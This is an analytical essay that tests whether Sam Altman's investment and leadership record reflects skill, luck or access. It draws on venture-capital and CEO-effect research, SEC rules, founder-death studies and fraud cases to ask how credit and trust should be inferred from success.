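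Reddit is Altman's best-documented investment. Fortune reports that he led its $50 million round in 2014, put in $50 million in 2021 and added $10 million later that year. Other investors presumably supplied part of the 2014 money, so if those were all his purchases, his total cost was between $60 million and $110 million. In February 2024, a month before Reddit went public, *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024) reported that the stake could be worth $435 million, or roughly 4 to 7 times that cost. By the end of October it was worth about $1.4 billion, or 13 to 23 times the cost. About $400 million of the increase came in a single day, after a good earnings report. Counted as one investment, Reddit would have missed TRAC's tenfold threshold in February and passed it in October, though Altman's skill presumably hadn't changed.

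### What outsiders can see of Hydrazine Capital

Altman and his brother Jack set up the venture firm Hydrazine Capital in 2012. Its best-documented outside investor is the University of Michigan, whose records Fortune obtained through a freedom of information request. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, lists $105 million for Hydrazine's second fund, $75 million for its fourth in 2023, and $18.7 million for Apollo Projects, an investment vehicle Altman set up with his brothers. Michigan was the only outside investor in the fourth fund.

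These are very large investments for Michigan, which rarely puts more than $50 million into a single venture fund. It put only $15.3 million into a $1.5 billion fund run by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the most famous venture firms. Michigan had been an investor in the second fund for some time when it invested another $75 million, which is fairly good evidence that it was happy with the results. But it did so in the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT had made Altman famous, and it has also invested directly in OpenAI, so it may have wanted the relationship as well as the returns.

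The EDU Ledger reports that Michigan's OpenAI investment came with a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion. The university hopes to receive that amount, but receiving it would not be evidence of Hydrazine's performance.

Regulatory filings give some idea of the funds' size. In March 2024, Massa and Galpotthawela, in *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*, used filings and Bloomberg's own estimates to put the Hydrazine funds at $1.2 billion and Apollo Projects at $434 million. They called the sources of Altman's wealth "relatively opaque". Ithildin's *Hydrazine Capital Management, LLC*, a page on an anonymous website that relays a March 2026 filing, lists gross assets of about $1.39 billion for Hydrazine and $553 million for Apollo Projects. More than a third of the Hydrazine total is in one special-purpose vehicle, a type of fund that usually holds shares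 in a single company.

Calculating a profit from these assets also requires knowing how much investors paid in and how much the fund has paid out. Hydrazine's second fund had $425 million in gross assets, excluding its associated vehicles. If Michigan's $105 million was all the money paid in, and the fund has paid nothing out, the assets are four times the amount invested. If other investors paid in another $200 million, the multiple falls to 1.4. If the fund has already paid out large sums, both multiples understate the return.

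No audited net return for any Hydrazine fund is public, though audited figures should exist, since an accounting firm audits most of the funds, according to Ithildin. Outsiders also cannot see what Altman paid for most of his stakes, how much cash he has received from them, or a full list of his failed bets. People who call Altman a great investor rely mainly on TRAC's count, a few famous names and Michigan's decision to invest again.

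### High-Flyer, where the results are easier to check

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund firm that uses computer models to trade shares. Listed shares have a daily market price, so nobody has to estimate what a holding is worth. A data company compiles the returns of High-Flyer's products alongside those of its rivals.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reports that High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025 and together held more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion). Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026) ranks it second that year among large Chinese quant hedge fund firms.

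The following year went badly. One High-Flyer product that follows an index of 500 mid-sized Chinese companies had the following results.

| Date in 2026 | Return since the start of the year |
|---|---|
| End of June | More than +20% |
| End of July | −3.8% |
| End of September | About +1% |
| 30 October | −18.6% |

The July figure comes from *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (李, 2026), in China's National Business Daily. All nine High-Flyer products with published results lost more than 20% that month. The October figure comes from *每日经济新闻：幻方量化部分产品大幅回撤 单月跌超15%* (中国经济网, 2026), on the news site China Economic Net. The June and September figures follow from the monthly losses in those articles.

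High-Flyer's products were generally down more than 20% for the year at the end of November, according to *李蓓业绩差？* (2026), a market commentary on the website JRJ (金融界). The figures did not include a sharp rally on 27 November.

Over longer periods the results are still good. One High-Flyer product had gained 520% in eight years, or about 25% a year, even after falling 10% in a week, according to *太惨烈！幻方也撑不住了，小盘策略单周净值暴跌10%，发生了什么* (金融界 [JRJ], 2026). But an investor in the fund chose to show off that product, so it may not be typical. *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (虎嗅 [Huxiu], 2026) gives an average five-year return of 114%. If that total runs to the end of 2025, it works out at 16.5% a year, but most of the gain came in 2025, and the four years before would have averaged only about 8%. A 20% loss in 2026 would reduce the six-year average to between 9% and 10% a year.

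Judging Liang's skill also requires subtracting the market's effect on returns. Professionals split a fund's return into beta, which comes from movements of the whole market, and alpha, which the manager adds or loses. In October 2026 an index of Chinese funds using similar strategies fell by 13.9%, according to the financial news group Caixin (财新, *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成*, 2026). The High-Flyer products with the worst published results lost about 19%, so most of their October loss was common to the industry. By the same reasoning, a good part of the 57% gain in 2025 probably was too.

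Even alpha can be misleading, because gains from a risk look just like skill until the risk stops paying off. *超额收益大缩水，3万亿量化私募求解阿尔法困局* (China Securities Journal, 2026) cites an industry source who said that the firms with the best excess returns in the first half of 2026 suffered most in the later falls. They had leaned towards technology shares, which produced both the gains and the losses.

High-Flyer's results used to matter a great deal for DeepSeek's governance, because a lab funded by its founder's trading profits has no outside investors to satisfy. But according to Huxiu, DeepSeek has since raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. About 20 billion came from Liang himself, and the rest from investors such as the internet company Tencent.

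### Testing results against luck

Suppose every early-stage bet has a 10% chance of returning tenfold and no investor has any skill. An investor who makes 20 bets can expect two hits. The chance of exactly k hits is C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k bets out of 20. Summed over five or more hits, the chance is 4.3%. Among 8,249 such investors, about 350 would have a hit rate of 25% or higher by luck alone.

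The figure of 8,249 investors comes from a study of real portfolios, *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026). The study took those investors and 26,522 startups from Crunchbase's records of announced funding rounds. The startup total adds up three funding stages, so some companies probably appear more than once.

1. They gave each startup a multiple, which was the amount it raised in its next funding round divided by the amount it raised in the current one. A startup that raised $2 million and then $6 million scored 3. One that raised nothing more within three years scored 0.
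2. They gave each investor the plain average of the scores in that investor's portfolio.
3. They replaced every deal in the portfolio with a random one from the same year, sector and region, and worked out the average again. They did this 1,000 times for each investor.
4. They compared the real averages with the random ones.

The two sets of results were very similar. Real investors' portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to average 5 or more, where skill at picking winners should be most visible. About 18% of portfolios scored zero because none of their startups raised money again, and this was roughly two percentage points less common among the real portfolios than the random ones.

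The researchers then asked whether the very best investors stood out. Even in a random draw somebody has to come first, and the winner among thousands will look brilliant. They therefore worked out what chance alone would give the investor in each place. For the investor ranked k out of N, the probability density of an average multiple M is proportional to:

S(M)ᵏ⁻¹ × ρ(M) × F(M)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here ρ(M) is the density of random portfolios at exactly M, S(M) is the share of random portfolios above M, and F(M) is the share at or below it. In the formula, k − 1 investors do better than M, one scores M, and the remaining N − k do worse. For example, if only 1% of random portfolios average more than 5, the best of 500 unskilled investors will still beat 5 with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%.

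Most real investors had results within two standard deviations of what was expected for their rank, though those at the top tended to be slightly below expectation. Knicker and colleagues conclude that an extreme result is not sufficient evidence of skill by itself.

A serious weakness of the study is that it uses amounts raised in place of valuations. If a startup raises $10 million at a valuation of $40 million, and later another $10 million at $400 million, its first investors have made almost ten times their money, but the startup scores 1. A company that becomes profitable and never raises money again scores 0, the same as a bankrupt one. Each score also covers a single step between funding rounds, whereas the returns that make an investor famous build up over many years.

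The ranking is also a poor test of someone like Altman. One lucky startup can produce a huge average in a portfolio of two, so small portfolios will tend to fill the top places. An investor who averaged 3 over 322 investments would rank below one who averaged 10 over two, even though the first result is far less likely to be luck. The researchers warn that their results do not prove that individual managers lack skill.

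### Evidence that some investors are better

Other studies follow the same firms over time. *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) found that returns persisted strongly from one fund to the next under the same managers. If results were pure luck, a firm's returns on one fund would not help predict its returns on the next. The data covered both venture capital funds and buyout funds, which buy whole companies.

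Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, separated lasting differences between firms from noise. They also removed the apparent persistence that arises because a firm's successive funds often overlap in time and face the same market conditions. They estimated that the best quarter of firms could expect to earn 7 to 8 percentage points a year more than the worst quarter. The gap is large, but individual results are so noisy that investors would struggle to tell which firms belong in which group.

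*Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* (2023), a later update by Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, found that persistence had held up better in venture capital than in buyouts. For buyouts, it largely disappeared when they used only the figures available while a firm was raising its next fund. Final results are much more informative than early ones, but they usually arrive after the next fund has closed.

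These findings are compatible with most top performers being lucky. Suppose a tenth of investors have enough skill to raise their chance of a tenfold return from 10% to 13%. With 20 bets each, about 11% of the skilled investors will get five or more hits, compared with 4.3% of the others. But the others outnumber them nine to one, so skilled investors make up only about a fifth of those with five or more hits. Researchers can therefore detect skill by following many firms through several funds, even if most of the top performers in a given year were lucky.

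### Good picking or good access

Altman's 322 bets are a much larger sample. If each had a 10% chance of a tenfold return, he could expect about 32 of them, but TRAC counted about 90. If the bets were independent, the probability of doing that well by luck would be less than one in a million billion, and even the luckiest of 8,249 investors would fall far short of 90.

But the 10% figure for an ordinary investor was invented, and Altman was choosing from an unusual set of startups. The next table shows how the answer changes with the average quality of the startups he could invest in.

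| Chance that a startup open to him returns tenfold | Expected hits in 322 bets | Chance of 90 or more by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | Practically none |
| 20% | 64 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 25% | 81 | About 1 in 8 |
| 28% | 90 | About 1 in 2 |

If a quarter of the startups willing to take Altman's money were going to return ten times his investment, he could have picked among them at random and had a reasonable chance of matching his record.

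*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) compared venture firms' first ten investments with their later ones. Each additional stock-market listing among the first ten predicted a listing rate as much as 8% higher among the firm's later investments, although the effect faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times. Firms did not go on to repeat this, but they did invest in later funding rounds and alongside more investors. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that early success improves a firm's access to deals, so an initial difference persists even if it came from luck. Gompers and colleagues proposed that reputation plays a similar role in founders' careers.

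Altman had unusually good access to founders, and much of it came with his job. Fortune notes that running Y Combinator put him in contact with a stream of talented founders who were eager for his guidance and money. He had known Reddit's founders since 2005, when they joined Y Combinator alongside him. TRAC's experience shows why such access matters. It tries to invest alongside the investors it believes it should follow, but sometimes struggles to get into deals because better-known firms can write bigger cheques.

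Access to startups may not fully explain Altman's hit rate. About 8.4% of his early bets became unicorns, while Chen and colleagues put Y Combinator's own success rate at 3.2%, which is the rate an investor would expect from choosing its startups at random. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a startup can reach a $1 billion valuation without meeting Chen and colleagues' definition of success, and Altman also invested outside Y Combinator. Still, the gap is some evidence that he chose well among the startups available to him.

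Backing from Altman may also make a startup more likely to succeed. Other investors notice who is in a funding round, and TRAC treats a startup as especially promising when two or more of its elite investors back it in a field they know. If Altman's backing brings in more money at a higher price, the startup's valuation rises, and so does his hit rate. He may also have given founders good advice. Either would help the startup without requiring Altman to be good at predicting which startups will succeed.

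The bets were not independent either, because Altman made many of them during a long technology boom that lifted most portfolios at once. A fair test would therefore compare him with other investors who were buying similar startups in the same years, as Knicker and colleagues do with their random portfolios, and preferably with investors who had the same access. Separating his judgement from that access would also require a list of the startups he turned down and what became of them, and no such list is public.

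## Dividing the credit between leader, team and institution

Even a complete list of Altman's investments and their returns would not show how much of the result was due to him and how much to the team, the institution or circumstances. Four practical questions help with this attribution.

1. Who chose the investment or product, and who had the final say?
2. Who built it?
3. What would the institution have achieved anyway, with an ordinary competent person in the job?
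4. What happened after the person left, both to the institution and to the person?

Someone can deserve all the credit for choosing a startup and almost none for building it. Shares of credit also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a startup earns $1 million a year but would earn nothing if it lost either its only engineer or its only salesperson. The whole $1 million depends on each of them. So admirers may be right that a company would have been nothing without its leader, but the same could be true of several other people.

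### Y Combinator's companies

Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator with three others in 2005, handed the presidency to Altman in early 2014. The table sorts some of the accelerator's best-known startups by when they joined.

| Joined | Startups | Who ran Y Combinator |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2013 | Reddit, Dropbox, Airbnb, Stripe, Coinbase, Instacart, DoorDash | Graham |
| Early 2014 | Cruise, Flexport | Graham during selection, Altman by the end of the programme |
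| Mid-2014 to early 2019 | Helion, Oklo, GitLab, Scale AI, Brex, Rippling, Deel | Altman, with Michael Seibel running the accelerator from late 2016 |
| After Altman | Whatnot, Supabase, Zepto | Geoff Ralston, then Garry Tan |

Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase, each worth tens of billions of dollars when it listed, all joined before Altman was president. He was a part-time partner from 2011, so he may have had some say in the later ones. The comparison is also a little unfair to him because startups take years to grow; DoorDash listed seven years after it joined. A better test would compare how many of each president's startups had succeeded after the same number of years.

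Small panels of partners, rather than the president, chose most of the startups after interviewing founders for about ten minutes each. Under Altman, the groups grew from about 75 startups to about 200, too many for one person to judge. Seibel has at least as good a claim as Altman to the startups that joined after Seibel took over the accelerator. But Altman recruited two nuclear energy companies, Helion and Oklo, himself because he wanted Y Combinator to fund more than software, so he can fairly take the credit or the blame for choosing them.

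By 2014 Y Combinator was already famous for Dropbox and Airbnb, and it kept finding valuable startups after Altman left. This suggests that much of its success is due to the institution. The expansion and the move into energy look more like his own contributions, since another president could easily have kept the firm small and stuck to software.

### One name, several roles

Lists of Altman's successes often mix companies he funded, companies Y Combinator funded and companies he advised. Fortune names Airbnb, Uber and Stripe among his best investments, right after describing how running Y Combinator gave him access to founders. But Airbnb and Stripe joined Y Combinator five years before he became president, and Uber never joined. He backed Stripe when it was barely a company and he was still running Loopt. That makes Stripe better evidence of his judgement than any stake he inherited with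 the job, though he moved in the same circle as its founders.

Credit is easiest to assign for a personal stake, because Altman made the decision and risked his own money. Y Combinator's stake belonged to the firm and its backers, and its partners chose it. An adviser deserves credit only for the advice. In 2009 Altman told Airbnb's founders to change the millions in their revenue projections to billions, which was bold and possibly useful, but they still had to build the company.

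Even Altman's "personal" investments are not all his alone. The Information puts their number at around 400. TRAC counted 322, but included only early-stage deals, which may explain some of the gap. The Information reports that he made many of the investments through Hydrazine, which also invested money from others such as Peter Thiel, or through Apollo Projects, which he shares with his brothers. Outsiders can't tell which of the brothers found or argued for a given company.

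Reddit shows how far the roles can overlap. Graham and his partners chose it for Y Combinator in 2005. The publisher Condé Nast bought it in 2006 and later made it a separate company. Altman then led its 2014 funding round, sat on its board for seven years and briefly served as interim chief executive. According to Fortune, by the time Reddit listed he held more shares than Steve Huffman, the co-founder who had returned to run it. Altman deserves credit for the 2014 investment and, as a director, for some of what followed, but Huffman and his staff did most of the building. Counting Reddit as a Y Combinator success under Altman gives him credit for Graham's decision.

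### How regulators treat results from an earlier firm

US financial regulators face the same problem when a fund manager changes jobs and the new firm wants to advertise the results from the old one. The rule is in the SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021); the SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees American investment advisers. A firm may advertise such results only if it meets four conditions:

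- **Same people.** Those primarily responsible for the results now manage accounts at the new firm.
- **Similar work.** The old accounts resemble the new ones closely enough for the results to be relevant.
- **Whole record.** The advertisement covers every account that the old firm managed in a substantially similar way. The firm may leave one out only if doing so doesn't materially improve the results or change the time periods it has to show.
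- **Disclosure.** The advertisement clearly says that the results come from another firm and gives any other relevant facts.

The people "primarily responsible" for past investment results are those who made the investment decisions. If a committee made the decisions, a committee with substantially the same members must manage the money at the new firm. The SEC warns that past results can be misleading when someone who contributed significantly to them is not on the new team. The new firm also needs the records behind the figures. It cannot reconstruct the figures from a sample of clients' statements, because it might choose only the flattering ones.

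SEC staff published two more answers about the rule in January 2026. *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule* (Allensworth, Porter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers cover how firms calculate fees in advertised results and which disciplinary orders count against someone, so they don't affect these conditions.

The rule covers investment advisers' advertisements, so praising Altman in a magazine doesn't break it. Its conditions are still a good test of whether an earlier record is relevant to a lab. The table leaves out disclosure, which is easy to provide.

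| Earlier record and present job | Same people? | Similar work? | Whole record visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: Y Combinator, then OpenAI | No, its partners mostly stayed behind | Only in part | No |
| Altman: his own investments, then OpenAI | Largely | No | No |
| Suleyman: Inflection, then Microsoft AI | Yes, most of the staff moved too | Yes | Mostly |
| Amodei: research at OpenAI, then Anthropic | In part, since several senior colleagues moved too | Yes | Only what OpenAI published |

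Altman's investments don't meet the relevance condition, even if he chose every one himself, because picking startups is different work from running a lab. Amodei has never had a startup exit, but his earlier record comes closer to meeting the conditions. A record can also meet the conditions without being good. Suleyman's record at Inflection, for example, is highly relevant to his present job, but the company was struggling to build a business when Microsoft hired him.

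The SEC does not normally treat a firm as a different one merely because its name or owner has changed. By that standard, DeepMind's work before Google bought it is part of the record of the lab Hassabis leads now. But in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab. The combined lab inherited Brain's discoveries, although Hassabis did not lead the work behind them.

### Investors who change firms

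The SEC's conditions are based on the idea that results follow the people who made the decisions. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* (2015), tested that idea for venture capital by tracking individual partners' investments over time and across firms. Partners who change firms make it easier to tell a good partner from a good firm. Suppose 20% of a partner's investments succeed at a firm where colleagues manage 10%, and the partner then joins another firm where 10% is normal. If the partner still gets 20%, the credit should probably go to the partner, but if the rate falls to 10%, something at the old firm had raised it.

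"Is a VC Partnership Greater Than the Sum of Its Partners?" estimates that venture capital partners' human capital is two to five times as important as their firm's organisational capital in explaining performance. It also finds that partners investing at the same firm at the same time differ in skill, which the firm's brand cannot easily explain.

This finding is the best evidence here for crediting an individual investor. But partners take their contacts and fame with them when they move, so the estimate for "human capital" may include deal access as well as judgement. People who change firms may also differ from those who stay. The finding makes it more plausible that Altman's own investments reflect something about him, but it is much weaker evidence that the startups other partners chose at Y Combinator do.

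### When a founder or an early employee dies

Founders usually leave a company for a reason, such as a quarrel or falling sales, and that reason may also affect how the company does afterwards. Researchers therefore study founders' deaths, whose timing normally has little to do with the business.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) starts with 16,127 Norwegian firms that had a majority owner and at least one employee in their first year. In 205 of them, the owner died before the end of 2010. The paper matches each of these with a similar firm, founded in the same year, whose owner survived, and compares how the two groups changed. For example, if sales fell from 10 million kroner to 6 million at the firms that lost an owner, and rose from 10 million to 11 million at the others, the estimated effect would be −5 million kroner (−4 million − 1 million).

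After the death, these firms were about 25% less likely to survive, and as a group they showed no sign of recovering four or five years later. They had not been doing worse beforehand, so a failing business is unlikely to have contributed to the death.

Becker and Hvide's later article, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and includes smaller owners too. Sales at larger startups fell by about 60% on average, while small ones were more likely to close. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* adds that the sample came from 73,000 firms, and that the effect was weaker if the founder had only provided money. Losing a founding chief executive also did much more damage than losing a hired one, which suggests that the upheaval of a sudden change at the top was not the only cause.

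So founders who work in their companies matter a great deal, at least in very small ones. The 2015 paper found no detectable effect in the largest fifth of firms, which included firms with nine employees. It also cites Johnson and colleagues (1985), who studied the deaths of senior managers at 53 listed American companies. Share prices fell on average, but they rose when the person who died was both founder and chief executive. Investors apparently thought some of those founders had stayed too long. A lab with thousands of employees is probably closer to the listed companies than to a Norwegian firm with six.

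Startups also have trouble replacing some people who are not founders. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used US census and tax records on startups founded between 1990 and 2015. It compared about 25,000 that had lost a member of the first-year team to premature death with closely matched startups that had not. For corporations, it defined "founders" as the three best-paid people in the first year, provided they were there from the start, and "early joiners" as everyone else on the payroll that year.

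| Who died | What happened to the startup |
|---|---|
| A founder | A larger fall in performance than for an early joiner, and a much greater risk of closing soon afterwards |
| An early joiner | Employment and revenue about 6% lower, with no recovery after ten years |
| Someone who joined in the second year | A temporary setback, over within two or three years |

Early joiners affected employment almost as much as founders did, and for almost as long. Choi and colleagues think that a new company's habits and unwritten knowledge exist mainly in the heads of the people who created them, so hiring a replacement doesn't restore them. Early joiners mattered relatively more in small teams, which fits this explanation.

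An average of 6% is large for one ordinary employee, and a startup has several. A founder who tells the company's story as theirs alone therefore leaves out people whose absence would have changed the company for at least a decade. But these studies measure what a company loses when someone disappears, which is not the same as talent, since a mediocre founder who kept all the contacts and passwords would also be hard to replace.

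### How much a chief executive explains

Researchers studying large companies have usually measured the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in companies' results that goes with differences between chief executives. They take many companies over many years and explain as much of the variation as they can by year, then industry, then company. The CEO effect is the additional share they can explain by adding the chief executive's identity.

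The method can find a CEO effect where none exists. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016) describes how Markus Fitza showed this in 2014. Fitza measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in real profits, then replaced the profits with random numbers and still got 13.3% on average. He subtracted 13.8%, the top of the range for random data, from the original 17.7% and concluded that only 3.9% could be distinguished from chance.

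The false effect arises because each extra category in such a model absorbs, on average, an equal small share of pure noise. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives, so adding chief executives to the model added 2,228 categories (3,627 minus 1,399). Dividing 2,228 by 20,348 gives about 11%, the same as the effect they found in random data.

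They accept that this happens but object to Fitza's subtraction. His random data consisted entirely of luck, while real profits are only partly luck, so he removed too much. A standard correction for the number of categories left a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and none in the random data. They prefer a multilevel model, which accounts for chief executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

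Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. The random numbers in his earlier work were independent, but real luck can persist from year to year. An oil boom, for example, may raise profits for five years, and if it coincides with one CEO's tenure, the multilevel model can count the extra profit as part of that CEO's effect.

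Quigley and Graffin seem right about the subtraction, and Fitza has a good point about lasting luck. The true figure could be anywhere from a few per cent to about a fifth. The highest estimate means that about a fifth of the variation in results is associated with who is in charge, not that a chief executive produces a fifth of the profits. In the same model, the company itself accounted for 21.1% of the variation, and half remained unexplained.

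The CEO effect may be larger at private companies. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, measured 23.8% at 1,501 large private Swedish firms and 16.6% at 178 listed ones. The gap was wider among firms matched for industry, size and profitability. Quigley and colleagues stress that a larger effect means companies' results depart further from what one would expect, for better or worse, not that their leaders are better. Private owners might take that as a reason to supervise a chief executive more closely.

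These methods cannot estimate the effect of a founder who has always been in charge. Researchers drop companies that had only one chief executive during the study period, because they cannot separate that person's effect from the company's.

### Who made OpenAI's breakthroughs

OpenAI's rise depended on a series of technical advances, some of them made elsewhere.

| Advance | Year | Who made it |
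|---|---|---|
| The transformer, the design behind modern language models | 2017 | Eight researchers at Google |
| Training AI on human judgements of its behaviour | 2017 | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model | 2018 | Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues |
| Scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data | 2020 | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others |
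| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 authors, with Tom Brown first and Amodei last |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | A team led by John Schulman |

Altman has a strong claim to credit for OpenAI's funding and the timing of ChatGPT's release, but a weak claim to the science behind these advances. He was not an author of any of the papers, and GPT-1 came out before he became chief executive in 2019. That year he brought in a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which helped pay for the large amount of computing that later models needed. He was also in charge when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had a capable chatbot at the time but had kept it from the public, so not every lab would have released one.

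Musk also claims some of the credit. He told CNBC in 2023 that OpenAI would not exist without him, saying he had provided early funding, helped recruit Sutskever and come up with the name. OpenAI answered in 2024 that he had given less than $45 million, while other donors had given more than $90 million. Both accounts could be true. An organisation may need its first donor as much as its first star researcher, and money given before others believe in a project can matter more than a larger sum later.

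Amodei left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues that included Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish. About a quarter of the GPT-3 paper's authors, including the first and last, were at Anthropic in its early days. That is too few to count as substantially the same team under the SEC's test. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main rivals, which suggests that much of the ability left with them. But OpenAI produced ChatGPT and GPT-4 after they left, so it had not depended on them alone. Anthropic's founders also took some reputation with them, as partners do when they change venture firms.

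Later departures are harder to interpret. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year, before it had a product. The valuation reflected their expectations of him rather than anything he had achieved without OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised about $2 billion in its first round. Schulman joined her, but in January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Their return suggests that an established lab has something researchers can't quickly replace with money and talented colleagues, perhaps its computing power or its hundreds of millions of users.

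Nobody can yet say how OpenAI would do without Altman, because he was gone for only five days after the board removed him in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, which is good evidence that they wanted him back, or wanted the share sale that his removal had put at risk.

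## Asking whether business success says anything about honesty

Altman's supporters can point to people who dealt with him and wanted to do so again. The University of Michigan invested in Hydrazine again after seeing how an earlier fund was doing, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded his return in 2023. Admirers often treat his past success and this continued support as signs of good character as well as ability, and infer that he can be trusted with power now.

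### The argument from repeated dealings

The best argument for inferring honesty from business success assumes only that successful people want to stay in business, not that they are good. Founders need the same investors, lawyers and engineers repeatedly, and these people talk to each other. A founder who cheats one of them gains once but loses later deals.

Suppose honest dealing with an investor is worth $1 million a year to a founder, and each year there is a 90% chance that the relationship will last another year. The relationship can be expected to last another 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 9, years and bring the founder another $9 million. Cheating the investor out of $5 million would be a bad bargain. If most founders face sums like these, a cheat should run out of partners, so a long list of returning partners is evidence of good faith.

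Markets punish some cheats. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) reported that 93% of the 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for misleading company accounts had lost their jobs by the time enforcement ended. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which concern for reputation restrained venture capital firms from taking advantage of others, and another in which venture capital firms suffered when companies they had backed committed fraud around a stock-market listing. The data in those two studies end in 2007 and 2005, before founders gained much of the bargaining power they have now.

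If cheating would instead bring in $50 million, the founder would come out ahead even after losing the $9 million. If the chance of the relationship lasting another year falls to 50%, its future is worth only $1 million, and cheating for the $5 million would also leave the founder better off. Twenty years of honest dealing over modest sums is therefore weak evidence of what someone will do when one decision is worth more than all their future deals, a situation the head of an AI lab could well face.

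### Why partners may return to a cheat

Partners can only punish cheating they notice. Charlie Javice sold Frank, a startup that helped students apply for financial aid, to JPMorgan for $175 million, about four times the headline price of Loopt. According to Dyck and colleagues, the bank later alleged that Javice had claimed about 4.25 million users when Frank had closer to 300,000. In September 2025 a court sentenced her to more than seven years in prison. Until JPMorgan sued in December 2022, Frank would have looked like an excellent exit on any list. Selling a company and committing fraud both take persuasion, so readers can't easily distinguish them using only a record of sales and funding rounds.

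Fraud can even keep customers coming back. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, used other clients' deposits to pay clients who wanted to withdraw money. Many stayed for decades because he always paid.

Partners who do notice dishonesty may still find it profitable to stay. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used the public records of about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. A year after misconduct, 52% of the advisers involved were still at the same firm, 21% had joined another, and 27% had left the industry. The paper roughly estimates that firing such an adviser saves the employer an expected $55,000, because advisers with misconduct in one year were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to offend in the next, and the average settlement was $550,000. But the advisers who kept their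 jobs brought in $52,000 a year more than those who left. An employer may therefore keep someone because the extra revenue nearly offsets the expected settlements.

Venture investors have even less reason to be strict, since one enormous success pays for many losses. Dyck and colleagues matched founders accused of fraud with founders of similar experience and background who had never been accused. Afterwards, the accused founders started as many new venture-backed companies as the others. This is a little less surprising given that the accusations include lawsuits that courts dismissed, and investors may have looked into some of the other accusations and found little wrong. Even so, raising money again is poor evidence that a founder was honest the last time.

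Loyal staff are ambiguous evidence too. *A Fish Rots from the Head Down*, a 2026 paper by Janine Crivelli and three colleagues, examines Theranos, the blood-testing startup whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for fraud. Employees both resisted the fraud and were complicit in it. According to the University of St.Gallen, where two of the researchers work, strong loyalty to a startup and its mission can help a fraud persist, especially when a founder has concentrated influence and the company has few safeguards. Honest founders with an inspiring mission also have loyal staff. But few of OpenAI's staff could have known what Altman had told the board.

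Repeated dealings are weakest as evidence of how someone treats people outside the deal. Patients received wrong diagnoses and late treatment because of Theranos, and unlike investors, they could not respond by withholding further funding. Among the criminal cases in Dyck and colleagues' data, investors were victims in 69%, members of the public in 22% and governments in 16%. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary savers than at firms that don't, and more in counties with older and less educated populations. Powerful partners can retaliate, so even a dishonest person has good reason to treat them well. Michigan's second investment suggests that Altman treated Michigan well, but it is weaker evidence of how he treats people who can't retaliate.

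### How success colours other judgements

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on unrelated ones. The business scholar Phil Rosenzweig applied the idea to companies in his 2007 book *The Halo Effect*. One of his examples is Cisco, which makes networking equipment. During the boom of the late 1990s, journalists praised its attention to customers and its skill in absorbing the companies it bought. After its share price collapsed, they called it arrogant towards customers and careless about acquisitions, though the company had had little time to change.

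A 1975 experiment by Barry Staw, which Rosenzweig also discusses, shows the effect without any real difference in performance. Staw asked small groups to forecast a company's sales and earnings, then told randomly chosen groups that they had done well and the rest that they had done badly. People told they had done well remembered their group as more united, better at communicating and more open to change than those told they had done badly.

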